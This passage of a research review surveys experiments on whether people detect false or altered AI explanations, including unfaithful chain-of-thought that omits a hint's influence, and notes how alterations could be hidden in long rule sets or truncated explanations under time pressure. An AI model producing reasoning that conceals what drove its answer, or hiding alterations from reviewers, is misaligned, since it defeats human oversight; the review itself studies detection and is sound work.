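Their 80 participants each judged whether ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last in the contest, using the lyrics, the names of the song and artist, the country and a 20-second recording. They then saw predictions supposedly from an AI and could change their answers. The researchers had generated these themselves, and the predictions were right half the time and often contradicted the participant's first choice. Half of the participants also saw explanations from ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked to explain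 each prediction as though a randomly chosen line of the lyrics had influenced it most.

Seven of the 40 people given explanations changed at least one answer to match the AI, compared with 10 of the 40 without explanations. Yet the group with explanations reported slightly more trust (median −0.22 versus −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2). Spillner and colleagues see a mismatch between people's behavior and their reported trust.

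The evidence for this is weak. Three people account for the difference in behaviour, and on average both groups followed the AI in only 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also given more correct answers before seeing the AI (70% compared with 63%), so its members may have had better reasons to keep their answers. Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in people's willingness to switch or their views of the AI, and they present the study as a first step.

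The participants' comments are more informative about detection. The researchers had told all participants that the AI used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. But some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo, which could not be determined from those inputs. An attentive reader could therefore have noticed, without access to the model, that a stated reason was not the AI's reason.

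Nobody pointed this out. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations, 10 found them at least somewhat plausible. Five others found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information to predict well, and one noticed that explanations for different songs contradicted each other. When asked what the AI had based its answers on, one person mentioned the melody and another the instruments. These two may have believed the explanations over the researchers' description of the AI. Still, the comments were voluntary, and the researchers never asked directly whether the reasons were genuine, so some people may have noticed the problem without mentioning it.

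### The reasoning text of language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can be an inaccurate record of how they reached the answer, even if no one has altered it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should have been 13, and later used 13 without mentioning the mistake. A reader could catch this because both numbers are in the text.

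Omissions are harder to catch. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a hint influenced reasoning models' answers, but the models mentioned relying on it less than 20% of the time. If the rest of the text is sensible, a reader who hasn't seen the hint is in much the same position as the law students who saw a summary without race and gender.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how the parts of an unaltered reasoning text depend on each other. They used texts that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for 15 simple maths problems. To find out whether one sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one.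 They removed randomness from the models' output so that any change had to come from the deletion.

Each of 80 participants answered 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they read a text up to a certain sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change that sentence if deleted. Exactly one choice was correct. Participants also saw what the model had written after the deletion. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and the best performers earned a bonus.

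Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Education and experience with AI made no clear difference. When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time, so people shared the same mistaken ideas about how the text worked.

One question suggests why. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, participants had to explain where the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" came from. The correct answer was a filler sentence saying that the model would go step by step. Without it, the model began writing a plan instead of stating the length. An obvious choice was the earlier sentence that repeated the length of each sprint, but deleting it had no effect because the model could still get the length from the problem.

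A reader who chose the obvious sentence would have understood the argument but not what caused the model to write the next sentence. Levy and colleagues therefore have good evidence that people misread these texts as a guide to the model's process. Their test provides weaker evidence about whether people misunderstand how the model reached its answer, because deleting a sentence could change the next one without changing the answer. It also didn't test detection directly, because participants saw only unaltered texts.

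Clearer writing may not help people catch an AI's mistakes. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compared ordinary reasoning text for maths problems with a version with self-contained steps for people to check. Participants found the new version more useful and easier to use, but it made no significant difference to how accurately they judged the AI's answers or how likely they were to correct its errors. The new version was considerably longer, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer steps.

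## How the design of the task changes detection

Besides rewriting an explanation, researchers can help people notice faults by changing the task. They can vary the question, what they show beside the explanation, the order of the steps, the training and feedback, and whether people know that some explanations are false. These choices probably affect detection a great deal, but researchers have seldom compared them using altered explanations. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as checking outputs against rules or looking for altered images, and may apply only partly to explanations.

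### Verification, simulation and counterfactual questions

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied verification, in which people check whether an output is consistent with an explanation. They told participants that a machine learning system had worked out which foods or medicines suited various aliens. Each question showed facts about one alien, rules describing its preferences, and a recommendation. Participants judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules, and half the time it did not. The researchers used aliens so that participants could not answer from their own knowledge.

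In a second set of experiments, the same group added two tasks (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*). In forward simulation, participants chose a suitable recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual task, they said whether changing one of the facts would affect the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation.

Forward simulation was the quickest. Verification took an estimated 4 to 16 seconds longer, depending on the experiment, and counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer. Lage and colleagues suggest that verification took longer because people first worked out the recommendation from the rules and then compared it with the one shown. If so, checking an explanation takes more effort than using it, and people may not check unless asked.

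Counterfactual questions were also the hardest, with odds of a correct answer between 0.18 and 0.69 times those for forward simulation. Someone who got 90% of simulation questions right would get 62% to 86% of counterfactual questions right. The true gap is probably larger, because the counterfactual questions were yes-or-no, so a guess was right half the time. Guesses were right less often on simulation questions, where people had to pick the foods themselves. The difficulty of counterfactual questions is discouraging for detection, because people often need to think about changed inputs to discover that an explanation has left something out.

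### Longer explanations and new concepts

Both sets of experiments also varied the rules by adding lines or introducing new concepts, such as "windy" for "coughing or checking the news". The table shows the estimated extra time in seconds, with the range covering the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues (verification only) | Lage and colleagues (all three tasks) |
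|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| Defining concepts on separate lines instead of writing them out where they apply | 11.8–15.3 | 7.9–13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 (not significant) |

Splitting a complicated rule into simpler steps with separate definitions made people slower, which neither group of researchers expected. This may be because people had to find and connect two lines instead of reading one.

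Accuracy changed much less. In the medicine version of Narayanan and colleagues' experiments, it fell slightly as the rules got longer and rose slightly with more new concepts, but Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of either. They had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could make up for harder rules by taking longer. In pilot studies, time limits made people much less accurate.

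The researchers wrote all the rules by hand, and there was no real model. An inconsistent recommendation was therefore a mismatch between the rules and the output, not an altered explanation of a model. Still, the extra time suggests that someone could make an alteration harder to find by putting it in a long explanation with many defined terms. It is unknown whether readers would take the time to check such an explanation without a particular reason.

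### What one verification question can expose

A simplified version of the alien task shows which alterations verification can reveal. Suppose a system gives these rules, which are deliberately arbitrary:

- If the alien is coughing or checking the news, it is windy.
- If it is a weekend and windy, the alien wants fruit and grains.
- If it is raining, the alien wants vegetables.

It is a dry weekend, the alien is coughing, and the system recommends strawberries and rice. The coughing means it is windy. Because it is also a weekend, the second rule applies, and the alien wants fruit and grains. Strawberries are a fruit and rice is a grain, so the recommendation is consistent with the rules.

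| What someone altered | Does this question expose it? |
|---|---|
| The second rule now gives vegetables and grains | Yes, because strawberries no longer fit |
| The third rule now gives candy | No, because it isn't raining |
| The first rule no longer mentions checking the news | No, because coughing is enough |
| The second rule and the recommendation now both give vegetables and grains | No, because they still match |
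| The system used the alien's home planet, and someone invented these rules to fit its recommendations | No, because the invented rules give the same recommendation |

Even when the question exposes a mismatch, participants can't tell whether someone altered the rules or the recommendation. More questions would help participants detect the second and third alterations, since a question about a rainy day or an alien checking the news could reveal these changes. But more questions of the same kind would not expose the invented rules if those rules always agreed with the system, so someone could answer every verification question correctly and still believe a false account of the system. Similarly, ordinary cases could not expose the misleading rule in Lakkaraju and Bastani's two-feature example.

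A counterfactual question could reveal that the rules were invented, but only if participants saw what the system actually recommended. If the alien moved to another planet, for example, the rules would give the same recommendation, but the system might not. In Lage and colleagues' version, participants worked out the answer from the rules alone, so a correct answer showed that they understood the rules but not whether the rules were true.

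### Changing the input to test an explanation

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let people change the input and see how a real model responded. They trained two models to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones: a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, and a neural network called BERT. Both were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for people, so participants had few reliable ideas of their own about which words should matter.

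The 173 participants were workers in the United States, divided into seven groups of about 25. Each spent around 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. They first guessed whether the model had classified a review as genuine or fake, then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in its classification. They could not change the experience the review described, but they could, for example, replace "My husband and I" with "We".

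During training, five of the groups also saw highlighted words. The highlighting, the model's output and its confidence updated as people edited. The test was the same but without highlighting, so it measured what people had learned.

LIME produced one kind of highlighting for BERT, and integrated gradients produced another. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral reference input to the actual input. For the last two groups, the researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT and highlighted words according to that model's weights. One of these groups also saw a list of the 40 words with the largest weights, 20 for each class.

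| Model | Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Drop in confidence, training (points) | Drop in confidence, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear | The model's own weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT | Weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
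| BERT | Weights from the imitation and word list | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. Forward simulation alone would therefore have shown no difference between the explanations, but the editing task showed large ones. People who had seen the word list changed BERT's classification in 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people without explanations. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations between words and outputs without understanding how the model combines them, which is enough to make an effective edit but not to predict the classification of a whole review.

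The evidence for the linear model is weaker. Arora and colleagues write that its weights significantly improved test edits (p < 0.05), but their 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, and their table marks the improvement as significant only at the 10% level.

Editing the text can test an explanation better than rating it, because editing compares the explanation with the model's behaviour instead of the reader's expectations. Suppose the highlighting suggests that a model classified a review as fake mainly because of the words "my" and "family". Readers may rate this explanation low if it seems odd, or high if they can think of a reason for it. But if they remove the two words and the model's confidence hardly changes, they have some evidence that the highlighting is wrong. If removing an unhighlighted word makes a large difference, the explanation has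 probably omitted something.

A single edit can still mislead, because the replacement word might also count towards "fake" or the review might contain so many other clues that removing one makes little difference. Readers therefore need to try several edits and compare the effects of changing highlighted words and other words. Arora and colleagues' participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, which gave them about 225 outputs to learn from.

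Participants made between 32% and 49% of their deletions and substitutions, depending on the group, to the fifth of words with the strongest highlighting. In the LIME group, 67% of first substitutions were to these words, the highest share of any group, even though changing words highlighted by LIME lowered BERT's confidence less than changing words highlighted by the other methods. The share fell to 49% when all of the LIME group's substitutions were counted. Some participants may have noticed that the highlighting wasn't helping, or they may have run out of highlighted words to replace.

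None of these explanations had been altered, so the experiment shows that editing can distinguish more useful explanations from less useful ones, but only suggests that it would help people detect false ones. The closest evidence on misleading explanations comes from Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study, in which only six students used the interactive tool.

### Judging explanations or making decisions

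Researchers can direct people's attention to the explanation, or give them a decision to make and let them use the explanation as they like. Buçinca and colleagues did both in their experiments on the fat content of meals. For the first approach, they asked people to predict the AI's decision. They call this a "proxy task" because it stands in for the decisions people would make with a real system.

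The two tasks gave opposite results for trust. When people predicted the AI's decision, they trusted it more when it showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients (3.55 versus 3.40 on a scale from 1 to 5). When they judged the fat content themselves, they trusted it more when it listed ingredients (3.68 versus 3.44). Both differences were statistically significant, and Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated the experiments.

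The results of the prediction task also showed no sign that the ingredient lists would make people worse at resisting wrong advice in the decision task. Even when the explanation was wrong, people's predictions were about equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, at around 40%. The trust ratings in the decision task were misleading too, since they were higher with the ingredient lists.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People can't predict an AI's decision without studying its explanation, but they can judge a meal while barely looking at it. When 11 people were asked to think aloud while making the decisions, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made these people pay more attention to the explanations. That is plausible, but a split of 8 to 3 could easily be due to chance.

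The prediction experiment came close to asking about detection when it had participants say, after each photograph, whether the AI had based its decision on appropriate examples or ingredients. When the simulated AI had misidentified the food, they said yes 47% of the time for similar meals and 50% of the time for ingredient lists. Over all photographs, the rates were 83% for similar meals and 79% for ingredient lists. Since a quarter of the explanations were wrong, this implies that participants accepted about 95% and 89% of the correct ones.

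Treating every "no" as a judgement that the explanation was wrong gives a d′ of about 1.7 for similar meals and 1.2 for ingredient lists. Both are higher than the 0.81 for Rahimi and Jain's highlighted reviews, probably because participants could compare the explanation with the food in the photograph. But the faults were simulated mistakes by the AI, not alterations to its explanations. The researchers asked this question only in the prediction task, so it is unclear how many faults people would have noticed while making their own decisions.

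### One explanation or two

The best evidence on how much seeing the original beside the altered version helps people detect manipulation concerns images, not explanations. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020) changed pixels in images so that a classifier would mislabel them. Some changes were small, and others were larger because they also had to get past an additional automated check.

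In one survey, participants saw 50 altered images and the 50 originals one at a time and judged whether each was altered. In another, they saw the images in pairs and chose the altered one. The researchers ran each survey for both sizes of change, with 25 people in each of the four surveys and no time limit. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in each.

| Size of the change | Accuracy with single images | Accuracy with pairs |
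|---|---|---|
| Small | 49.8% | 58.8% |
| Large | 85.0% | 95.7% |

For the large changes, signal detection theory predicts most of the improvement from showing images in pairs. Someone who gets 85% of single images right, without favouring either answer, has a d′ of about 2.1 and should get about 93% of pairs right. For the small changes, the theory predicts no improvement, because people could not tell single images apart at all. Pairs seem to have helped because viewers could compare the two images instead of judging whether one looked odd. Nanda and colleagues describe 58.8% as close to random, but guessing would be very unlikely to produce that result over 1,250 judgements, at least if the judgements were independent.

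Showing participants the reference explanation alongside the altered one should also help them detect alterations that look natural on their own, such as slight noise on the scores. Participants who do no better than chance with single explanations might do better with pairs. But when the reference explanation is available, a program can also compare the two, and it will find every difference. People would then be more useful for judging whether a difference matters.

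### Judging before or after the answer

People may judge an explanation differently once they know the right answer. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* describes an experiment in which 155 people saw photographs, many of them blurred, each with a label and a heatmap. They rated each heatmap before and after seeing the photograph without blur. The researchers wanted the first rating to be free of hindsight, because a person who has seen a clear picture of a fish can't easily judge how much the heatmap would have helped to find it.

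Some heatmaps came from an ordinary model, which often highlighted the wrong places when the photograph was blurred. Others came from a model trained to highlight the same places in a blurred photograph as in a clear one. With slightly blurred photographs, people rated the ordinary model's heatmaps much less helpful than the other model's, at 0.15 compared with 1.56 on a scale from −3 to 3. The differences in ratings grew slightly after people saw the clear photograph.

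Two participants' comments show how knowing the answer can correct both kinds of error. One thought that a misplaced heatmap made a blurry picture clearer, then realised that "it's in the wrong spot". Another said a heatmap highlighted the wrong thing, but took this back after seeing that the picture showed a dog. If the researchers had asked only at the end, they would have missed both mistakes. However, everyone gave the ratings in the same order, so some of the change may come from rating the same heatmap twice.

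It is also doubtful whether better-informed ratings are better judgements of faithfulness. In a separate experiment, 32 people saw the clear photograph first and marked its most important parts. They then saw the photograph again, sometimes blurred, with three heatmaps side by side, and rated how well each heatmap represented the label. When the photograph was blurred, the heatmap that the ordinary model had produced from the *clear* photograph received the highest average rating, 7.83 out of 10. The heatmap that the same model had produced from the blurred photograph on the screen received only 3.05 to 4.98, depending on the amount of blur.

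The second heatmap was the genuine explanation of how the ordinary model had classified the blurred photograph, and the first was effectively a substitute. People preferred the substitute because it highlighted the object named in the label. They did not fail at the task, because this was what the researchers had asked them to judge. But a researcher who used such ratings to measure detection would count the substitute as genuine and the genuine heatmap as false. Knowing the right label helps people judge which part of a photograph a heatmap should highlight, but the model may have used a different part.

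### Practice, feedback and warnings

Training and screening determine whose ability a study measures. Lage and colleagues gave participants a tutorial and up to two sets of three practice questions, and kept only those who answered every question in one set correctly. This left 367 of the 900 people they recruited. The screening removed people who were rushing through for the payment, but it also limited the results to people who could already follow the rules. In a detection study, similar screening would help separate people who can't read an explanation from those who read a false one correctly and accept it.

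Participants in an earlier study finished all their training before the test and found it hard to remember what they had learned. Arora and colleagues therefore followed every two training reviews with a test review. They did not compare the two schedules, so it is uncertain how much the change helped.

Feedback may help people notice that an explanation doesn't fit the model, but it also makes their later ratings harder to interpret. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, for example, people might have given low ratings because they knew they had done badly. Telling people whether the model's output was right helps them judge the model, while showing them how the output changes after an edit helps them judge the explanation. Feedback on whether an explanation was altered would train people to recognise that particular alteration, though they might instead learn to spot a quirk of the display.

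Warnings are the least studied of these choices. None of the experiments discussed here compared people who knew that some items were false with people who did not. A warning can make people look more carefully, but it can't give them information they lack. Nanda and colleagues' participants knew at least that they had to look for alterations, and may have known that half of the single images were altered. They could take as long as they liked, but when the changes were small they did no better than guessing.

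## Time pressure and attention

Nanda and colleagues' participants had unlimited time, but many people who see explanations in their jobs have only seconds or minutes for each case. In most tasks, people make more mistakes when they hurry, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. A common account is that people accumulate evidence while they look. If every second added the same amount of independent evidence, sensitivity (d′) would grow with the square root of the time, so a person with a quarter of the time would have half the sensitivity.

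Explanations don't fit this simple model very well. A reader takes in five highlighted words almost at once and gains little from looking longer, but a reader checking ten rules can't notice a change to the ninth until they reach it.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research on anchoring, in which people start from the first information they receive and gradually adjust away from it. Under time pressure, they may stop adjusting too early. A model's label could be such an anchor, and a hurried reader may then be more willing to accept whatever explanation comes with it.

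### What a deadline can do to hits and false alarms

Suppose readers with unlimited time object to 80% of altered explanations and 20% of unaltered ones. A deadline might make them worse at telling the two apart, make them more inclined to accept explanations (a higher criterion, c), or force them to answer some questions without checking. The table shows the result of each, using invented effect sizes.

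| Effect of the deadline | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Sensitivity falls by half | 66% | 34% | 0.84 | 0 |
| Criterion shifts towards acceptance | 63% | 9% | 1.68 | 0.50 |
| Readers toss a coin for 40% of explanations | 68% | 32% | 0.94 | 0 |
| Readers accept 40% of explanations unchecked | 48% | 12% | 1.12 | 0.61 |

Lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion both reduce the hit rate to about 65%, so a researcher who recorded only hits could not tell them apart. The false alarm rate rises to 34% when sensitivity drops but falls to 9% when the criterion becomes stricter.

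Lower sensitivity and random guessing produce almost the same error rates, so distinguishing them requires other evidence. If readers guess at the last moment, their responses should cluster just before the deadline. Readers who guess at random on 40% of explanations will also miss at least 20% of even the most blatant alterations, while readers with somewhat lower sensitivity would probably still catch these.

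If readers accept explanations unchecked, their hit and false-alarm rates both fall, which looks like both a criterion shift and a loss of sensitivity. But these readers were as accurate as before on the explanations they checked. The same pattern would appear if readers ran out of time before reaching the altered part of a long explanation and accepted it by default.

### Experiments with time limits

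Verification is the timed task most similar to detection. In pilot studies by Narayanan and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers set a time limit and also when they only asked people to respond quickly. As time ran out, people preferred to answer rather than risk giving no answer, which suggests that guessing caused at least part of the drop. The researchers don't report how long the limit was or how accurate people were, so the size of the effect is unknown.

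Swaroop and colleagues provide more detail about a different outcome, people's reliance on an AI's advice. Participants chose a medicine for each of a series of sick aliens, using the alien's symptoms and a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, an acceptable but second-best one for 20%, and a wrong one for 20%. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommended medicine.

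Some participants had no AI. Some saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately, and others saw them only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mixture of the three arrangements. In the timed version, one clock counted down the whole session and another counted down a suggested 60 seconds per alien, plus 20 seconds for revising an answer after the advice. When the 60 seconds ran out, the clock turned red and went into negative numbers, but nothing else happened.

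In an experiment with 316 people, half worked with the clocks and half without, each for 20 minutes. Participants scored 1 for choosing the best medicine, 0.5 for the second-best and 0 for a wrong one. Overreliance is how often they gave the AI's answer when it was not the best.

| Help from the AI | Clocks | Seconds per alien | Average score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 0.66 | – |
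| None | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Advice first | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |
| Mixture | No | 76 | 0.73 | 50% |
| Mixture | Yes | 54 | 0.73 | 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% when the advice came first was significant (p = 0.008) and is good evidence that hurried people accept poor advice more often. But not all of these people were careless. Half of the AI's poor recommendations were second-best medicines that did treat the alien. Someone in a hurry could reasonably check such a recommendation, find that it worked and move on, but they would still count as overrelying.

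An earlier experiment with 159 people gave less clear results. Each person worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without the clocks. When the advice came first, overreliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.13). People who had worked with the clocks kept up much the same pace after the clocks were removed, so their later untimed shifts were a poor comparison.

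Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI tools, describes the evidence that time pressure increases reliance as "robust". It cites a study by Rosbach and colleagues, but their extended analysis, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), found mixed results. In that study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. With the AI's help, the experts moved significantly closer to its estimate when time was short. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate in about 7% of cases overall, and no more often with the time limit than without it, but the resulting errors were larger under time pressure.

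Rosbach and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied less. Whether people answer before seeing the AI's answer may explain some of the disagreement. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found that people who had already given an answer usually relied less on the AI when they had less time to revise it. People in a hurry may simply keep the answer they already have, whether it is the AI's or their own. However, in Swaroop and colleagues' own experiment, overreliance under time pressure rose slightly even among people who answered first. If people in a hurry do tend to keep the answer they have, time pressure would make detection harder, because readers can usually accept a finished explanation by doing nothing but need a reason to object to it.

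Greinecker (2025) adds some support in *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, an experiment in which 239 people looked for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded pictures while an AI suggested whether he was there. Half of the decisions had a time limit. Time pressure made people less accurate and less confident, and they trusted and followed the AI more. Some participants also saw imitation LIME heatmaps, which made them faster and more likely to follow the AI, but no more accurate. All of the heatmaps were imitations, so the experiment can't show whether people would have told them from real ones.

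### Forbidden features and short explanations

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a task that is closer to detection. Participants saw an alien's measurements, a doctor's diagnosis, and scores for how much each measurement had influenced the diagnosis. They had to decide whether the doctor had used a forbidden measurement, the alien's "glow". They practised on ten cases with the right answers and then judged 30 more.

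People did best with faithful scores that included even small influences (p < 0.01 against each of the other three kinds). One alternative kept only the two largest scores and set the rest to zero, so it could give glow a zero even when the doctor had used it. One participant given these explanations became suspicious because the source "seems to think Glow was 0 even in the non-compliant examples". The participant could detect this omission only because the practice cases showed when the doctor had broken the rule. Across all the tasks in the study, four of the 156 participants expressed doubts about their explanation's validity.

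The researchers put no time pressure on the detection task. They used time pressure in one version of forward simulation, where participants predicted from the measurements and scores whether an alien was healthy. One clock showed the time left for all the cases, and another showed a suggested time for the current one. The researchers don't state the limits, but a sample screen shows 6 minutes 58 seconds left overall and 13 seconds for the current alien. Among all participants, no difference between the kinds of explanation was significant. In the better-scoring half of each group, people seem to have done better with the two-score explanations than with the complete ones (p < 0.01). The groups had about ten people each, and the researchers report no test of timed against untimed performance.

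Short explanations plausibly suit people in a hurry, who have to multiply each measurement by its score and add up the results to predict the diagnosis. But an explanation with only two scores also makes it easy to hide a third influence. A company that gives busy staff the explanations they can use fastest may therefore be giving them the ones in which they are least likely to notice a forbidden feature.

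### Inattention without a deadline

People may also skim explanations when nobody is hurrying them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which participants predicted whether 15 university students would finish their studies or drop out. Participants saw a table of data about each student and gave a first answer. They then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer, with no time limit. Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 saw no explanations. The others saw explanations that showed the importance of each piece of data through highlighting, a bar chart or text.

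People took a median of 5.9 seconds to give their final answer, and in 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. This hidden test was failed by 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test in the questionnaire.

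The researchers first concluded that almost nobody had taken the task seriously, but later doubted their test. They had hidden an instruction to give a wrong answer in the explanation for the easiest of the 15 cases. Everyone who saw it had already given the correct answer, and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read the explanation. The researchers also thought they had hidden the instruction too well. Participants were about as accurate as people who did the task in a laboratory, and those who answered quickly were no less accurate than those who took their time. Some people may also have failed the test because they read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew to be wrong.

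Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% for their first answers to 72.3% for their final ones (p < 0.001). Spillner and colleagues conclude that participants must have got useful information from the suggestions and explanations. But the suggestions alone could account for the increase, because the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases and anyone who always copied it would have scored 73%. The accuracy figures also include people who saw no explanations.

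When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Counting rejection of wrong advice as a hit and rejection of right advice as a false alarm gives a hit rate of 66%, a false-alarm rate of 52% and a d′ of about 0.36. People could therefore tell right advice from wrong to a small extent, though their knowledge of the subject may have helped them more than the explanations did.

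The hidden instruction is perhaps the closest this experiment comes to an altered explanation. Anyone who read it would have noticed that it didn't belong, so most people's failure to act on it probably has little to do with their ability to judge explanations. People spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Readers are therefore most likely to miss an altered explanation when it comes with an answer they already expect.

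### What response times can show

A very short response time can rule out careful reading, since a person can't read all of a 100-word explanation in two seconds. A long response time is much harder to interpret, because the person might have been checking the explanation, struggling with a difficult case, reading slowly or answering a message.

In the student experiment, final answers were correct 75.1% of the time when people took less than two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than 20. People may have spent more time on the cases they found hard, where they were also more likely to be wrong. The extra time itself probably didn't make them less accurate.

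People also took about four times as long with a text explanation as with none, after adjustment for other differences, and were more likely to change their answer. But among people without previous experience of AI, those who saw the text changed to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Although they spent longer on the explanations, they hardly distinguished good advice from bad.

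People may answer slowly for reasons other than the length of the text. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people predictions by the language model GPT-4o about people's income or students' grades. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations had similar average lengths across styles and appeared word by word, and timing began only once the whole text was on the screen.

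The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), including when it was wrong. In exploratory analyses, Marusich and colleagues found signs that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) found some evidence in the other direction. It tested whether people could work out an AI agent's goal from several kinds of explanation. With one kind, which described the agent's best action, people took longer over correct answers than incorrect ones (p = 0.029). The researchers ran a separate test for each kind of explanation, so one result of this strength could be due to chance. Careful checking plausibly does take time and improve accuracy in some cases,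 but response times alone aren't enough to tell when that has happened.

Swaroop and colleagues report that people who overrelied more also answered faster, with highly significant correlations of −0.04 with the clocks and −0.02 without them. This result needs care because correlations this small can't be significant with about 138 people. The numbers may be regression slopes or a mistake.

### Making people think before they accept advice

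If people don't check explanations, a designer can try to make them think before they accept the AI's answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for medical emergencies, mentions two ways to do this: delaying the advice or requiring a provisional decision first. Researchers call these "cognitive forcing" strategies.

In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with 316 people, overreliance under time pressure was 44% among people who gave a provisional answer before seeing the advice and 59% among those who saw the advice first (p = 0.04). Answering first took 14 seconds longer per alien, so a person would treat about 22 aliens in 20 minutes instead of 29. Average scores did not differ significantly. Without time pressure, the two arrangements did not differ significantly in time, score or overreliance.

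Having people answer first may be worth the extra time for some people and some cases. Swaroop and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of the timed group with the mixed arrangement. Among the half of participants who overrelied most, scores on hard puzzles rose from 55% to 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did about equally well either way, so for them answering first mostly added time.

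People may also dislike having to think first. Spillner and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three cognitive forcing designs with ordinary explanations. The forcing designs reduced overreliance more, but participants liked them less.

Overreliance measures only how often people accept bad advice, so it can fall because they reject more advice of every kind, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Swaroop and colleagues note that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to a recommendation. In the student experiment, people who took longer over their first answer were less likely to change it, and people kept a wrong first answer 52% of the time when the AI was right. Researchers need to report how often people reject good advice, as well as how often they accept bad advice, to find out whether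 giving a provisional answer first improves judgement or only makes people less willing to accept advice.

The benefit is even more doubtful for altered explanations. Someone who has already decided that a review is negative, and why, is well prepared to notice a wrong label or an explanation that highlights irrelevant words. But they will also compare the explanation with their own reasons, so a false explanation that matches those reasons might become more convincing.

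### Deadlines and altered explanations

There seems to be no published experiment in which people judged both altered and unaltered explanations with and without a time limit, so researchers can only infer the effect of time pressure from related tasks.

Those tasks make it likely that a tight deadline would reduce hits, particularly when the alteration is in a long set of rules or when people have to compare several cases to find it. The change in false alarms is much less certain. Narayanan and colleagues' pilots suggest that people would guess, which would bring both rates closer to 50%, whereas the increase in reliance on advice suggests that they would accept more explanations, which would lower both. The size of the deadline's effect is unknown, because the 18-point increase in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment concerns poor recommendations and can't be converted into a number of missed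 alterations.

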